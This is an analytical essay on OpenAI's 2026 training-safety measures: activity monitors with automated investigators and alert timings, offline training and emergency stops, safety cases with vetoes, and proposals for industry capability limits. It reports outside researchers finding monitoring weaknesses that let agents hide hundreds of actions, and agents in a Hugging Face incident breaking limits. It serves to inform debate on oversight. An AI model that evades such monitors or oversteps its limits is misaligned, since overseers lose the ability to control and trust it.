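Before the July incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning. It did not monitor every training run or test in which a model could use tools. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

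The system's detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to slower, more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning they can read. The system also notifies staff of the most serious alerts.

OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If a model needs 1,000 chips to produce its output during a run, monitoring that output takes about 200 more. The amount varies considerably between runs, and the percentage doesn't apply to all of OpenAI's computing. Still, it is a substantial amount for a company that has kept models private for lack of capacity.

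OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert was false, and were expected to pause the work if they couldn't. An agent that acts every few seconds could therefore take many actions in the up to one hour between detection and a pause.

By November, OpenAI was training its models offline, and its systems would stop work automatically if they detected a model had reached the internet. Staff could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop is probably the more important improvement, because the 35 seconds start only after someone decides to act.

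Neither measure helps if the monitor misses the problem. According to BNN Bloomberg, METR and Redwood Research said in October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

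### Safety cases for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. Unlike a test report, a safety case has to explain why the test results justify deployment.

On 28 September, three days before it resumed training, OpenAI published draft guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

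The documents would cover how OpenAI trains a model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
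4. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. OpenAI also needs a plan to stop every affected run if a new discovery invalidates the safety case.
5. After a serious incident, OpenAI investigates the cause, tells affected outsiders as soon as possible and publishes its findings when the investigation ends.

The individual vetoes are stronger than the Preparedness Framework's review, in which the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations. But the guidelines give vetoes only to people who work for OpenAI, not to outside auditors or governments. OpenAI was still introducing the procedure when it published the guidelines, so it is unclear whether the runs that resumed on 1 October had complete safety cases.

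A safety case for training is also hard to make because training changes the model that the case is about, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can argue about a particular design. Before the run, the developer has to rely on evidence from earlier models and smaller runs. It can update the case during training, but only if its tests reveal the changes that affect safety.

### Pachocki's case for slowing down

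In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His role makes this a more serious challenge to the company's usual confidence than most outside criticism.

Pachocki's main concern was generalisation, meaning whether a model will apply what it learned in training to new situations. Developers can reward a model for following written principles, but this works reliably only if training covers enough kinds of situation. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but broke other limits they should have respected. Developers can also build on the good behaviour a model has learned from text. But with enough further training on very hard goals, the model may learn to distort well-meaning reasoning to suit the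 goal.

Pachocki did not expect researchers to have a satisfactory theory of generalisation soon, at least without help from stronger AI. He therefore thought checking whether training had worked was arguably even more important than improving the training. OpenAI's main check was to read its models' chains of thought, which had become less reliable with Astra. Pachocki added that models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which makes it harder to keep training from shaping the reasoning.

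He hoped for voluntary slowdowns, and he also wanted company policies such as the Preparedness Framework to become widely mandated safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that OpenAI would, if necessary, hold back further scaling even if it had to do so alone.

Yet Pachocki was also steering OpenAI's research towards AI that improves itself, because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier, even though he didn't think greatly accelerating such research was right for the field as a whole. This is the usual dilemma of a race, in which each company does something it would prefer that none of them did.

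His best reason for continuing was that progress in safety had often come from progress in capability. Reasoning models, for example, gave researchers chains of thought to read. But the same example can support a slowdown, since later advances are now making those chains of thought less useful, and developers need time to find a replacement.

### The proposal for agreed limits

In late November, Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". The promise would last until laboratories understood their models' behaviour and had better ways to monitor it (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Developers would also agree on common tests and on ways to check each other's safety claims.

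Altman and Brockman took up the idea in their 30 November proposal, which would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards before each step up in capability. Constantin said the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind, and said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost".

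The November proposal would replace iterative deployment as the rule for deciding when to build a stronger model. Suppose a model passes every test, but nobody can follow its reasoning. Under the older doctrine, OpenAI could release it carefully, watch what happened and use the lessons to build a stronger one. Under the proposal, OpenAI would have to wait to build the stronger model until it could show that its safeguards were good enough, even if the current model had done nothing wrong.

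Iterative deployment could continue much as before below the limits. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 less than two weeks before Altman and Brockman published their proposal. Pachocki also wanted developers to build safety cases "iteratively", using each stage of research as evidence for the next.

Proof before progress would still depend on one model resembling the next. If a dangerous ability appears only in very large runs, smaller runs won't reveal it, and even a careful safety case could be wrong. Mowshowitz's objection to assuming continuous progress therefore applies to the new approach too. But reviewers would at least have to look for such a jump in ability before the run, whereas under the older doctrine they might learn of it from an accident.

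### No number and no enforcer

Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to those that didn't. Pachocki had not named a first limit either. He expected the next transformative capabilities to begin at a perplexity score of 0.70, which OpenAI could have offered as a starting point for negotiation. Without a number, the limit does not require any company to change its plans.

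Perplexity also does not measure what a model gains from later training, and both of OpenAI's pauses concerned later stages, especially reinforcement learning. A company could stay within a perplexity limit and still use reinforcement learning to train a far more dangerous agent. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to capture those gains, but he did not specify them.

Stanciuc reported that Altman has said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. That is a good principle, but the Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards under certain conditions if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could apply the principle without waiting for an agreement by dropping that clause and specifying how far it would let its ability to monitor its models decline. It did not specify such a limit when it released Astra.
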